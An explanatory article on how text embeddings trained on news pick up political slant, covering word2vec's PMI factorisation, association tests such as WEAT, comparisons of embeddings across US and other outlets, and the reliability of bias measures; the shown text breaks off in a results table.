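# Political bias in text embeddings trained on news, and the limits on where they can be used

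## How an embedding can learn the slant of the news

Political bias in a text embedding is a systematic difference in how the embedding treats politically opposed people, groups or ideas. A text embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word, a sentence or a whole document. A training program uses a large body of text, called the corpus, to set the numbers so that pieces of text with similar uses have vectors that are close together. It does this without definitions of the words. Much of the corpus is news, which is plentiful and already edited. The best-known vectors from word2vec, a program that Google released in 2013, were trained on Google News articles.

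Other software then uses the vectors for a downstream task, such as finding documents, sorting articles by topic or scoring how favourable a sentence is. The people who run these tasks seldom know the outlet mix, meaning which outlets supplied the training text and in what shares. If the mix leaned left or right, the vectors may carry that lean into a task where nobody is considering the news sources. How far they do so may depend on the domain, meaning the outlets, country, period and type of text that a model learned from or is later applied to.

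### Static embeddings, contextual embeddings and dense retrievers

Word2vec produces static embeddings, in which each word in the vocabulary has one vector, usually of 100 to 1,000 numbers, that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Liberal" has the same vector in "liberal senators" and in "a liberal helping of gravy". The vector blends both uses, and because newspapers use the word far more often in its political sense, a vector trained on news mostly reflects that sense. GloVe, a static method from Stanford University, fits its vectors to a table of how often words occur near each other.

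A contextual embedding gives a word a different vector in each sentence. The standard example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by guessing hidden words in its training text, using vectors that it builds for each word from the whole sentence. This separates the different senses of a word, but it does not remove slant, because the best guess for a missing adjective before "tax plan" still depends on which adjectives appeared there in the training text.

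A dense retriever searches a collection by turning the query and every document into vectors and returning the documents whose vectors are nearest the query's. Developers usually build one by further training a contextual model on pairs of queries and relevant documents, so slant could come from the model's original training text or from the pairs. Because the retriever ranks documents by distance, a small difference in distance can determine which article a reader sees first.

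### What word2vec computes

Word2vec is the easiest of these to follow from text to vector, because its training has a known end point. In the version called skip-gram with negative sampling, the program moves a window along the text, covering a centre word and a few words on either side. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour (its context vector). For every centre word w and neighbour c in the window, training raises the dot product of w's centre vector and c's context vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Training also draws k words at random from the corpus and lowers their dot products with w.

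Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where all this nudging leads. Their answer uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of association that linguists already knew:

PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / ( #(w) × #(c) ) ]

Here #(w, c) is the number of times w and c occur as a pair, #(w) and #(c) are the counts for each word, and |D| is the number of pairs in the corpus. The fraction compares the actual count with the count that chance would give. PMI is zero when two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when they meet more often. If the vectors have enough dimensions, training settles at

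w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

for every pair. A single pair is enough to see why. Each real occurrence pulls the dot product up and each random draw pushes it down. The pull weakens as the product grows while the push strengthens, and they balance where e raised to the dot product equals the actual count divided by k times the chance count. Taking logarithms gives the equation.

Word2vec therefore implicitly factorises an enormous table with a row for each word, a column for each context word and a shifted PMI in each cell. That is, it finds two much smaller tables, the word vectors and the context vectors, whose product reproduces the large one. The shift, log k, is the same in every cell, so if two newspapers differ in the PMI of a pair of words, embeddings trained on them with the same settings will differ by the same amount in that pair's dot product.

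That is the ideal case. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells, and a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce it exactly. With k set to 1, vectors of 100 numbers missed the best value of the training objective by 31 per cent, and vectors of 1,000 numbers missed it by 7 per cent. Training sacrifices accuracy on rare word pairs first, because the objective penalizes errors on frequent pairs more heavily. The word pairs an outlet prints every day should therefore be among the best preserved in its embedding.

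The equation also relates a word to its context, whereas most users of embeddings compare two words. Two words end up close together when their rows in the table are similar, which can happen even if they never appear together. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), a sociological paper on reading cultural associations from word vectors, gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which end up close together if both often appear near "work" and "job". Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that training must bring similar words together, though in practice it does.

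### Two newspapers and one headline

Suppose there are two newspapers, A and B, and cut the text of each into 10,000 windows. In both papers "immigration" appears in 200 windows and "crime" in 500. If the words fell independently of each other they would share 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 windows. In B they share exactly 10. In A they share 40. With logarithms to base 2,

PMI in A = log2 [ 40 × 10,000 / (200 × 500) ] = log2 4 = 2

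PMI in B = log2 [ 10 × 10,000 / (200 × 500) ] = log2 1 = 0

The base only sets the unit. Word2vec works in natural logarithms, in which A's figure is about 1.39.

The rows of the PMI table can serve as word vectors. Each dimension then has a name, and one of them is "crime". Many simple systems represent a headline by the average of its word vectors. If every word in the headline "Senate debates immigration bill" except "immigration" has a PMI of 0 with "crime" in both papers, the headline's value on the "crime" dimension is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 with A's embedding and 0 with B's.

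A sentiment program now scores the headline. It gives the "crime" dimension a weight of −0.5 because text about crime was mostly negative in its training examples. The other words contribute +0.1 through the remaining dimensions.

Score with A's embedding = (−0.5 × 0.5) + 0.1 = −0.15

Score with B's embedding = (−0.5 × 0) + 0.1 = +0.1

The program labels the same headline negative in one case and positive in the other. The program's weights have not changed, and the headline does not mention crime.

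The label flips only if the text is borderline. If the other words had contributed +0.3, the scores would have been 0.05 and 0.3, both above zero, and a test that compared only labels would have missed the difference. Length also matters. In a sentence of twenty words, the value on the "crime" dimension falls to 0.1, and with the same +0.1 from the other words, A's score is +0.05. Averaging over more words weakens the association, so a loaded word affects the score of a headline more than that of a long article in which it appears once.

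Unlike those in the toy example, real word2vec dimensions have no names and do not line up between separately trained embeddings, so an experimenter has to train the sentiment program afresh on each embedding. Otherwise the example is close to experiments researchers have run. *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* studies models trained on the content of individual outlets, 47 of them in the United States, and other researchers have compared how sentiment programs score Chinese headlines when the embeddings are trained on differently censored text.

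Two published works describe similar scoring steps. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) described a deliberately crude sentiment method that scores each word by its closeness to positive and negative words and adds up the scores. They had found that European-American first names lay closer to pleasant words than African-American names did in vectors trained on a crawl of the web, so swapping one for the other in a film review would change the review's score. ConceptNet's tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying* builds such a system, training a classifier on lists of positive and negative words and then applying it to whole sentences.

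### Where the extra pairs come from

A reader cannot tell from the arithmetic why newspaper A has thirty extra windows. Slant is a consistent political lean in how a source selects, words or frames the news, and selection, wording and framing each change the counts differently.

Selection is the choice of which stories to cover. If newspaper A's editors send a reporter to every trial with an immigrant defendant, while newspaper B's editors prefer stories about visas and farm labour, "immigration" and "crime" will appear together more often in A, even though neither paper has printed a loaded sentence.

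A newspaper's choice of words determines which words' co-occurrence counts its coverage adds to. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measures a newspaper's slant from wording alone, by how closely its language resembles that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. The vocabulary comes from the 2005 Congressional Record. According to an NBER digest of the work, *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?*, the index uses the 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other, including "death tax" for Republicans and "tax cut for the wealthiest" for Democrats. Democrats tended to call the death tax the "estate tax". A newspaper that adopts "death tax" puts "death" beside "tax" every time it covers the subject, and its sources' criticisms of the tax are counted with that phrase instead of with "estate".

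An embedding can also learn slant from the words around a politician's name. Word2vec counts "corruption" near a senator's name in the same way whether the sentence accuses the senator, quotes an opponent's accusation or reports an acquittal. A newspaper that regularly gives one party's critics the last quotation will therefore give that party's politicians harsher neighbours in the embedding, even if every quotation is accurate. A contextual model can in principle tell an acquittal from an accusation, but it still learns from how often each appears beside each name.

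An embedding can learn a lopsided association from statements that are true and fair. The clearest evidence concerns gender. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) examines which documents in a corpus make an embedding associate science with men and the arts with women. It defines a document's contribution as the bias score of the full embedding minus the score of an embedding trained without that document. Retraining once per document was impractical, so the paper derives an approximation and applies it to New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. The articles that raised the bias most were largely reports on the work of male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries of astronomers and a list of sixty new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. Such articles can be entirely accurate. An article on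 the glass ceiling for women in astronomy was among those that lowered the bias most.

They then checked the approximation by removing sets of articles and retraining, and the predicted changes matched the real ones almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985). Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1 per cent of the corpus, cut the bias score of a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing random articles almost never made a significant difference. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so they affected the score indirectly, in the same way that "doctor" and "lawyer" end up close together in an embedding. These figures can't be assumed to hold for politics, but the mechanism isn't specific to gender. If a newspaper covered one party's trials more fully than the other's, an embedding trained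 on its articles would pick up a similar kind of bias.

An association can also reflect real facts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the gender association of 50 occupation words with the share of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics, and found a correlation of 0.90. Similarly, a politician's name may lie near "indictment" because a grand jury indicted the politician. The embedding is still politically biased in the sense used here, because it treats political opponents differently, and it may do harm in a program that scores sentiment. But the outlet need not have slanted its coverage. To show that slant caused the association, one needs a comparison, such as another outlet's coverage of the same events.

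### Measuring an association

Researchers rarely read the PMI table directly. They measure angles between the finished vectors. The basic quantity is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / ( |u| |v| )

where |u| is the length of u. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. To continue the toy, let "immigration" have the values 2 and 1 on the dimensions "crime" and "jobs" in newspaper A, and 0 and 1 in newspaper B. Let "burglary" have the values 2 and 0 in both. The cosine of "immigration" and "burglary" is 4 ÷ (√5 × 2), or about 0.89, in A and 0 in B, and the two words may never have shared a window in either paper.

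A political axis is a direction in the vector space drawn between two opposed sets of political words. The method comes from work on other oppositions. In *The Geometry of Culture* a gender axis is the average of differences such as man − woman, he − she and him − her. For politics one would pick n pairs, say "Republican" and "Democrat", "conservative" and "liberal", write r for the right-hand word and l for the left-hand word of each pair, and compute

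z = (1/n) × Σ (r − l)

position of w = (w · z) / |z|

The second line is the projection of w onto the axis, which equals the cosine of w and z when w has length 1. Positive values lie toward the right and negative values toward the left, and reversing the order of subtraction would swap them. Averaging over several pairs is meant to cancel what is peculiar to any one pair, but it leaves in whatever they all share. For example, if one party held the White House for most of the period the corpus covers, the axis will partly measure closeness to power.

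The most widely used test is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled on a psychological test of reaction times. It takes two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In a political version X and Y might be the surnames of Republican and Democratic politicians, with A a list of pleasant words and B a list of unpleasant ones. The association of one word w is

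s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

and the effect size is

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over y in Y ] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y

When all the vectors have length 1, s is the dot product of w with an axis that runs from the average unpleasant word to the average pleasant one, so WEAT and the political axis are closely related. The effect size can be at most 2, and it was 1.50 for flowers against insects with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. The test also gives a p-value, which is the share of all splits of the target words into two equal groups that would give a larger gap than the real split.

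A large d in a political result can rest on small differences in angle, because the formula divides by the spread, so shrinking every association tenfold leaves d unchanged. The score also averages over a handful of words, some of them rare, and a few documents are enough to move the vector of a rare word such as "hers". Partly for this reason, Brunet and colleagues could reverse the score in their GloVe embedding of the New York Times by removing 0.07 per cent of the articles.

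### The ratings used to label outlets

To relate any of these measures to left and right, a researcher has to know which way each outlet leans. Many studies of US news use ratings from AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. AllSides gives each outlet or writer one of five labels (Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right, Right), which correspond to ranges on a scale from −6 to +6. Center runs from −0.99 to +0.99, and Left begins at −3. The ratings come chiefly from panels of reviewers drawn from left, center and right, and from surveys in which ordinary Americans judge an outlet's articles without knowing the source. AllSides' *Media Bias* page lists more than 2,400 sources. The journalism institute Poynter (2021) reported that two commentators praised the organisation's stated method, and noted that it does not explicitly rate editorial standards. AllSides does not rate accuracy either,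 because it considers that a publication can be accurate and still biased.

The labels apply to outlets and writers, not to individual articles. In the review procedure that AllSides (2026) introduced in February, six reviewers score 15 headlines and 7 full articles from an outlet's homepage, and AllSides combines the scores into one rating that gives the articles more weight. The Bulwark, the first outlet reviewed this way, moved from Lean Right to Left, with a score of −3.57. The reviewers noted that the bias varied between articles. Because the rating method changed at the same time as the label, the move does not show how much the outlet itself had changed.

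When a study gives every article its outlet's label, it applies a rating based on 22 pieces, or somewhat more under the older procedures, to thousands of articles, often from other years. If a Left and a Right outlet both print the same wire-service report word for word, the report gets both labels. A model trained to predict the labels can also score well without detecting slant, by recognising an outlet's house style, its bylines or the city it covers.

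## Comparing embeddings trained on different news outlets

If embeddings pick up an outlet's slant, those trained on different outlets with the same settings should differ in ways that match the outlets' politics. David Rozado and Musa al-Gharbi tested this on 47 outlets popular in the United States in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* (*Journal of Computational Social Science*, 2021). They gathered 27 million news and opinion articles from 1975 to 2019 and trained a separate word2vec model on each outlet's articles for each five-year interval. Their main results come from the models for 2015 to 2019, trained on more than 10 million articles.

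### Scoring an outlet from its vectors

Rozado and al-Gharbi drew six political axes in each model. One used words for personal ideology, with "conservative" and "right-leaning" at one end and "liberal" and "left-leaning" at the other. Another ran between the names of the two parties. The other four used people's names: presidents since the Second World War, senators in office in March 2020, 35 influential journalists from each side, and public figures from two newspaper lists of influential conservatives and liberals.

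They then looked at where positive and negative words fell on each axis. For a sentiment word i, let s_i be 1 if a published word list marks it as positive and 0 if the list marks it as negative. Let p_i be the cosine of its vector with the axis, which here points from right to left. The outlet's score is the correlation over all the words in the list,

a = corr(s, p)

A score above zero means that positive words tend to lie nearer the left-wing end than negative words do. For example, if "honest" and "kind" are at 0.3 and 0.1, and "lazy" and "cruel" are at −0.1 and −0.3, the score is 0.89. Adding 0.2 to all four positions doesn't change the score. This is useful because the everyday uses of a word like "liberal" could shift a whole list of words along the axis for reasons unrelated to politics.

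The researchers tried 19 sentiment lists and chose a list of 526 personality traits because its scores agreed slightly better with human ratings of the outlets. Choosing a list that way favours a high correlation, but the other 18 gave similar results. The researchers also checked that a model trained on one newspaper captures ordinary facts. In their *New York Times* model, occupations with more women lay nearer the female end of a gender axis, and senators' positions on a party axis reflected their actual parties.

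To avoid infringing copyright, Rozado and al-Gharbi released the articles with common words removed and the remaining words shuffled within a moving ten-word window. Models trained on the shuffled text gave similar results. The scores therefore depend mostly on which words occur near each other, and very little on who did what to whom in a sentence.

### Left, centre and right outlets

Right-leaning outlets tended to associate negative words with liberals, Democrats and left-wing public figures, and positive words with conservatives, Republicans and right-wing public figures. Left-leaning outlets showed the reverse. Outlets that AllSides rated as centrist had milder associations, mostly in the same direction as those of left-leaning outlets.

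The outlets' scores correlated with their AllSides ratings at above 0.7, so the ratings account for about half of the variation in the scores. The correlation was substantial on all six axes, even though the axes use different words and names. Much of this correlation can come from the gap between left-wing and right-wing outlets, so it doesn't show that the method can rank two outlets with the same label.

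A low score for a party does not necessarily mean an outlet is hostile to it. Sentiment lists count "suffering" as negative along with "dishonest", so an outlet that often described a group as victims would appear to dislike it. To distinguish hostility from descriptions of suffering, Rozado and al-Gharbi took 357 pairs of opposites, such as "unselfish" and "selfish", drew an axis through each pair and measured which axes lined up with the political one. In left-leaning outlets, the words at the conservative end included "dishonest", "hostile" and "unfit". In right-leaning outlets, "incompetent", "crooked" and "wicked" were at the liberal end. Most of these words describe bad character, and few describe suffering.

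Even so, the reason for a single association can be impossible to determine. In the embedding trained on one prominent left-leaning outlet, "illegal" lay strongly toward the conservative end. The outlet may often have written about conservatives breaking the law, or it may have reported, accurately, that conservatives were worried about illegal immigration. Either kind of coverage puts the same words together. The authors therefore rely on the pattern over hundreds of words and warn against reading much into any one of them.

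The study also estimated which associations reach more readers by weighting the five most visited outlets in each of the five AllSides categories by their web traffic. The weighted average leaned left on most of the six axes, but the result was not significant on any of them, and combining the six p-values gave 0.075. A pooled test of all 150 measurements gave 0.002, but it counted each of the 25 outlets six times, and an outlet's six scores are unlikely to be independent. The evidence that left-leaning associations reach more readers is therefore weak.

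### Change between 1975 and 2019

The associations grew more partisan on some axes between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019. The increase was significant for party names and influential public figures in left-leaning outlets, but only for senators in right-leaning outlets. The outlets already leaned in the same directions in the earlier period, so the politics of the Trump years can't fully explain these leanings.

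The analysis of the longer trend uses only the axes for ideology, party and presidents, because few of the senators and journalists on the other axes were in the news in the 1970s. Left-leaning outlets became more partisan on all three (p = 0.002, 0.002 and 0.023). For right-leaning outlets, the trend was borderline on the party axis (p = 0.05) and not significant on the other two (p = 0.55 and 0.40). The right-leaning outlets had usable online archives only from 1996, so their trend lines were fitted to just five intervals, and the tests could easily miss a real change.

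The set of outlets also changed. More outlets have archives for recent years, and if the newer ones are more partisan, the average rises even when no outlet changes. When Rozado and al-Gharbi used only 11 popular outlets with full archives since at least 2000, they still found mild evidence of a trend on the left and no significant trend on the right. They suggest two explanations for the trend on the left, and the embeddings fit both. After Fox News arrived in the mid-1990s, it may have drawn conservative viewers away from other outlets, some of which then catered to the more liberal audience that remained. Alternatively, Republican politicians may have moved further from the centre than Democrats did, and the coverage followed.

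Evidence from television gives some support for the timing. *Does Local News Stay Local?* (Wanner, Hager and Field, 2025) summarises earlier work by Ding and colleagues, which found that CNN and Fox News covered similar topics in different contexts. This difference in context grew sharply around 2016 and was largest in 2020.

### Why two separate spaces must be aligned

Rozado and al-Gharbi calculate each score within a single model and compare only the scores across models. Directly comparing two outlets' vectors for "immigration" is harder because separately trained models do not share a coordinate system.

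The reason lies in what word2vec computes. Training depends only on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. If Q is a rotation, then

(Qw) · (Qc) = w · c

for every word and context, so a rotated copy of a model fits the text exactly as well as the original. Which copy training arrives at depends on the random numbers it starts from. Suppose a first run on one newspaper gives "immigration" the vector (2, 1) and "burglary" the vector (2, 0). A second run on the same text could give (−1, 2) and (0, 2), which is the first result turned by 90 degrees. Within each run the cosine between the two words is 0.89. Between the runs, the cosine of "immigration" with itself is 0, although not a word of the newspaper has changed.

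Alignment undoes the turn. Take the words that both models contain, with vectors x_i in one and y_i in the other, and find the matrix W that makes

Σ | W x_i − y_i |²

as small as possible. If W may only rotate or reflect, the problem is called orthogonal Procrustes and has an exact solution. Put the vectors in the columns of two matrices X and Y, factorise YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and set W = UVᵀ. Some researchers allow W to be any linear map, which can also stretch the space. There is a case for this, because multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix, and the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose, also leaves the dot products unchanged. But a more flexible map can also absorb some of the real differences between the outlets.

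Both versions assume that the two outlets use most words in the same way. The map brings each such word's two vectors, one from each outlet, close together, and the researcher interprets the remaining distances as differences in use.

### HuffPost and Breitbart

In *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) used this method to look for biased words. They trained one model on 101,000 articles from HuffPost, chosen as a left-wing outlet, and another on 81,000 articles from Breitbart, chosen as a right-wing one, all from 2010 to 2020. They hypothesized that, after alignment, a biased word's vectors in the two models would be further apart than a neutral word's, because the outlets would use biased words differently.

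The result depended on which words the researchers used to fit the map between the embeddings. When they used the 3,000 most frequent words, 25 per cent of the roughly 30,000 shared words had a cosine similarity of 0.4 or less with their counterparts. When they used the whole shared vocabulary, the figure fell to 6 per cent, which removed about three-quarters of the apparent disagreement between the outlets. They chose the second map.

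They then read the 1,000 words that lay furthest apart, of which 387 were names and 59 were abbreviations or noise. They judged that 172 of the remaining 554 words, or 31 per cent, could induce bias in a reader. Their conclusion gives lower figures, about 25 per cent without the names and short words and about 15 per cent with them, and does not explain the difference. More seriously, they did not read a matching sample of words that had stayed close together. If 31 per cent of those could also induce bias, distance would not help researchers identify such words.

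A direct test did not support the hypothesis that biased words differ more between outlets than other words do. Spinde and colleagues started from 87 words on divisive subjects, such as "welfare" and "border", picked out strongly opinionated words that lay near them, and kept those that at least three of four student volunteers called biased. The median cosine similarity between the two outlets was 0.60 for these words and 0.56 for the whole vocabulary, so the biased words differed slightly less than was typical. The 3,334 shared words that appear in an existing lexicon of biased language had a median of 0.52, so they differed only slightly more than the whole vocabulary.

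One possible explanation is that two opposed outlets can use a loaded word in the same way about different people. If both use "corrupt" as an accusation, the word's vector may hardly differ between them, and the difference will appear in the vectors of the politicians they accuse. Names were the largest group among the most distant words, but the 31 per cent figure excludes them. Their vectors also differ for reasons unrelated to politics, for example when the same surname belongs to a senator in one outlet's coverage and a football coach in the other's.

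The two models also differed in quality. The Breitbart model was trained on 39 million words and solved 38 per cent of a standard set of word analogies, while the HuffPost model was trained on 68 million words and solved 50 per cent. Some of the distance between the embedding spaces therefore probably comes from poorly estimated vectors.

### How much distance comes from chance

Any two models trained on different samples of text will place the same word some distance apart, even if both samples use it identically. Robinette, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Frankly Speaking*, call this distance the noise floor and measure political words against it. They used 10,420 email newsletters that members of Congress sent to constituents from 2010 to 2025, but their method would suit news equally well. They trained one model per party per year and rotated each Republican space onto the Democratic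 one for the same year. For each of 16 election terms, they took the 100 shared words closest to it in frequency and calculated the share whose positions differed less between the two parties' models than the term's did.

Most of the election terms differed no more between outlets than ordinary words of similar frequency. "Election" never rose above the middle of its comparison group, but "certification" rose from the 18th percentile in its first three years to the 72nd in its last three. Without the comparison group, the distances for all 16 terms would have looked like partisan disagreement.

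Robinette and colleagues found a clearer contrast in each word's nearest neighbours. By 2024, "voter" lay near procedural language about voting in Democratic newsletters and near phrases about proof of citizenship and removing noncitizens in Republican ones. Because lists of neighbours also vary by chance, the researchers split each party's newsletters into random halves, trained a model on each half and counted how many neighbours the halves shared. They treated a difference between the parties as meaningful only when the parties shared fewer neighbours with each other than the two halves of either party's newsletters did. Smaller samples are still a problem. Democrats used "illegal" about one-seventh as often as Republicans, and its vector in their models changed sharply from year to year, probably because there was too little text to estimate it reliably.

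### Comparisons that need no mapping

Another approach is to train embeddings for both sides in one space from the start. Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026), in *When Words Divide*, did this with posts from left-wing and right-wing Reddit forums. Before training, they replaced each political word with a tagged version, so that "patriot" became patriot_R in right-wing posts and patriot_D in left-wing ones. The two versions get separate vectors, while each untagged word has one vector for both sides, which makes the two sides' vectors comparable. The drawback is that this method assumes both sides use every untagged word alike.

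The word "radicals" appeared near "marxists" and "leftists" in the embeddings of right-wing posts, and near "reactionaries" and "antigovernment" in those of left-wing posts. Between 2008 and 2023, the left-wing and right-wing embeddings drifted further apart for 119 of 850 political words (14 per cent), drew closer for five and showed no trend for 566 (67 per cent). At the 5 per cent significance threshold used, chance alone would make about 17 words drift apart, so it does not explain the increase. The right-wing text also grew from 1.4 million words in 2012 to 21 million in 2020, which could account for some of the movement, since word2vec places frequent words more reliably than rare ones.

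Researchers can also compare relations inside each embedding space. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained one word2vec model on liberal text and one on conservative text, each on 69 million words. News from 11 liberal and 13 conservative outlets made up 56 per cent of the text, and the rest came from podcasts and campaign emails. In each model they drew 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative, and measured the angle between every pair of axes. Rotating a space does not change these angles, so they could subtract one model's figures from the other's without aligning the spaces first.

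Kozlowski and colleagues then did the same with eight large language models, which they instructed to answer as either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For each model, they calculated the difference between the liberal and conservative figures for all 528 pairs of axes. These differences had an average correlation of 0.64 with the word2vec differences. Random error in the word2vec training could hardly produce such agreement, but the two sources may not be fully independent, because the language models' training text may include the same outlets. Kozlowski and colleagues chose their word2vec settings after comparing several, and they report no result for the news text alone.

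Misalignment itself can be informative. *We Don't Speak the Same Language* (2020) treats comments from different news channels' audiences as different languages and translates between them. It pairs "Cooper" in comments from CNN's audience with "Hannity" in comments from Fox News's, because each audience uses the name of its own channel's presenter in nearly the same contexts. *Partisan US News Media Representations of Syrian Refugees* (2022) applies the method to articles from left- and right-leaning media, using a list of known word pairs to fit the rotation. Some of the mismatches it finds are near-synonyms, such as "robust" and "comprehensive", which differ more in style than in politics.

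### Outlets outside the United States

There are fewer studies from other countries, and they rarely ask the same question. *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990* (2019) has the closest design, with one word2vec model per newspaper per decade, but it measures gender bias. The scanned pages contained so many errors that its authors had to discard every word that was not in a Dutch dictionary. The vocabulary roughly doubled over the period for some newspapers, but the authors expect this growth to matter little because they measure bias relative to each model.

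A single left-right axis does not suit every country. *Measuring Issue Ownership using Word Embeddings* (2018) sorts Swedish outlets into left-wing, right-wing and nativist groups, and an axis between the first two has no obvious place for the third. For the conflict in Ukraine, *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises* (2017) arranges outlets from pro-Kremlin to anti-Kremlin and from pro-Ukraine to anti-Ukraine. Its word2vec vectors were trained on 600 million words of Russian-language news from Russia and Ukraine. It leaves out articles in Ukrainian to keep the comparison fair, so the vectors cover only part of the Ukrainian press.

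*Language Matters*, by Ozbagriacik and Dubossarsky, trained classifiers to predict whether an article came from a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning outlet in Turkey. The best single model, a Turkish version of BERT, was right 70 per cent of the time on articles from six outlets, with topics balanced across them. Balancing the topics stops the classifier from relying on what each outlet covers. It may still recognise an outlet's house style, which would help it a lot when there are only six outlets. None of these results shows whether the correlation of 0.7 found in the United States would hold elsewhere.

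### The missing neutral point

A score of zero on Rozado and al-Gharbi's scale means that positive and negative words lie equally close to both political sides. The two researchers do not call this neutral coverage. The scale can't be checked against neutral coverage, because nobody has a set of events known to have received it. Accurate reporting of one party's criminal cases could also move a score away from zero.

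Using the average of the sampled outlets as zero instead would make the scores depend on the sample. Adding three left-wing outlets, for example, would make all the others appear further right. It is also unclear whether news agencies are a neutral baseline, even though outlets of every kind print their reports. Rozado and al-Gharbi found mild left-leaning associations in the Associated Press and Reuters, but the scores cannot show whether the agencies lean left or the zero is too far right.

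Shared news agency text also makes outlets harder to compare. When a right-leaning outlet prints many agency reports, the associations in those reports mix with those in its own writers' articles, which may make the outlet look less biased than it is. For this reason the authors warn against concluding that left-leaning outlets are more biased, even though their scores lie further from zero. Kozlowski and colleagues reduced the problem by deleting duplicate articles and heavily reused passages before training.

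*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a paper on race in word embeddings, questions the usual assumption that the two ends of an axis are symmetrical and equally informative. This assumption is also doubtful for a political axis, since "liberal" and "conservative" have different non-political uses and an outlet may name one far more often than the other. A score near zero can also hide strongly favourable or harsh treatment of both parties. In a study of news photographs, *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025), the *Wall Street Journal* and CBS News portrayed politicians of both parties favourably. They scored as fairly neutral on a scale that subtracts one party's score from the other's, as would an outlet that was equally harsh to both.

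The ranking of outlets on a bias scale does not depend on where the scale's zero point is set. A researcher can therefore say that one outlet's vectors are more favourable to Democrats than another's, but not which are closer to fair.

### From a difference to its cause

Researchers can detect an outlet's political slant in embeddings trained on its text, but comparing two outlets cannot show what caused the difference between their embeddings, because the outlets differ in owners, writers, audiences and choice of stories all at once. A stronger design follows one outlet through a change, such as a new owner. Wanner and colleagues collected video captions from eight local television stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought between 2014 and 2017. After the purchase, stations spoke less about weather, school and sport and more about the president and the federal government. The national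 news also changed over those years, so the researchers compared stations within a single year as well. Stations that Sinclair already owned in 2015 used more language about the national election than stations it had yet to buy did in 2016, the election year. Such a change in the choice of stories would also alter an embedding trained on the stations' text.

*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) studies how journalists' own politics affect what they write by following those who change outlets. It measures slant with a contextual model and checks the result against more than 10,000 articles that paid readers rated individually, instead of giving every article its outlet's label. An outlet's vectors may also partly reflect the readers it writes for. In embeddings of Reddit comments, *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* finds a correlation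 of 0.40 between partisan and moral language when right-wing users write in their own forums, and of 0.12 when they write in mixed ones.

These comparisons also do not measure harm. Neither Rozado and al-Gharbi nor Spinde and colleagues used the vectors to score headlines or rank search results. An outlet's score on a political axis does not show how many headlines a sentiment program built on its vectors would get wrong. Finding that number requires running the program and counting its errors.

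## Whether the measures of bias can be trusted

A bias score is evidence about the news only if the embedding captures what the words mean and another reasonable method gives a similar score. In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) tested both conditions on US news. They collected 520,798 articles published by 47 online outlets between 2010 and 2021, and used AllSides ratings to divide them into liberal (285,398), neutral (89,675) and conservative (145,725) sets.

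The researchers measured social bias, not political bias. Social bias is prejudice or stereotyping about groups such as women, ethnic minorities or Muslims, and an embedding can have it without treating the two political parties differently. The researchers expected social and political bias to go together because psychology studies had found that conservatives reported more prejudice against groups that challenge traditional values, and that liberals placed more value on social equality. They therefore expected conservative articles to contain stronger stereotypes, and a good measure to detect the difference.

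However, those studies surveyed people, and a newspaper's text is not a survey of its readers' attitudes. Frequent reports of attacks on Muslims could also look like hostility to Muslims, as they could with sentiment scores.

### Four embeddings of the same articles

Spliethöver and colleagues made embeddings of each set in four ways. The first was plain word2vec. The second, a "frequency-agnostic" method, trained another network to predict from a word's vector whether the word was rare, and adjusted the vectors to make its predictions fail, so that rarity affected them less. For the third, they trained BERT further on the articles and then gave it each word alone, an unnatural input for a model trained on sentences. For the fourth, they ran ordinary BERT on every sentence containing a word and averaged the resulting vectors.

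They checked the embeddings against two lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the embeddings' cosine similarities, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They then ran WEAT for gender (with career and family words), ethnicity (African-American and European-American names) and religion (Islam and Christianity). The WEAT columns below give the liberal score first, then the conservative.

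| Embedding | Word similarity | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.15, 0.23 | 0.06, 0.10 | 0.30, −0.30 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.63, 0.76 | 0.56, 0.66 | 1.17, 1.18 |
| Further-trained BERT | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.28, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.87, 0.44 |
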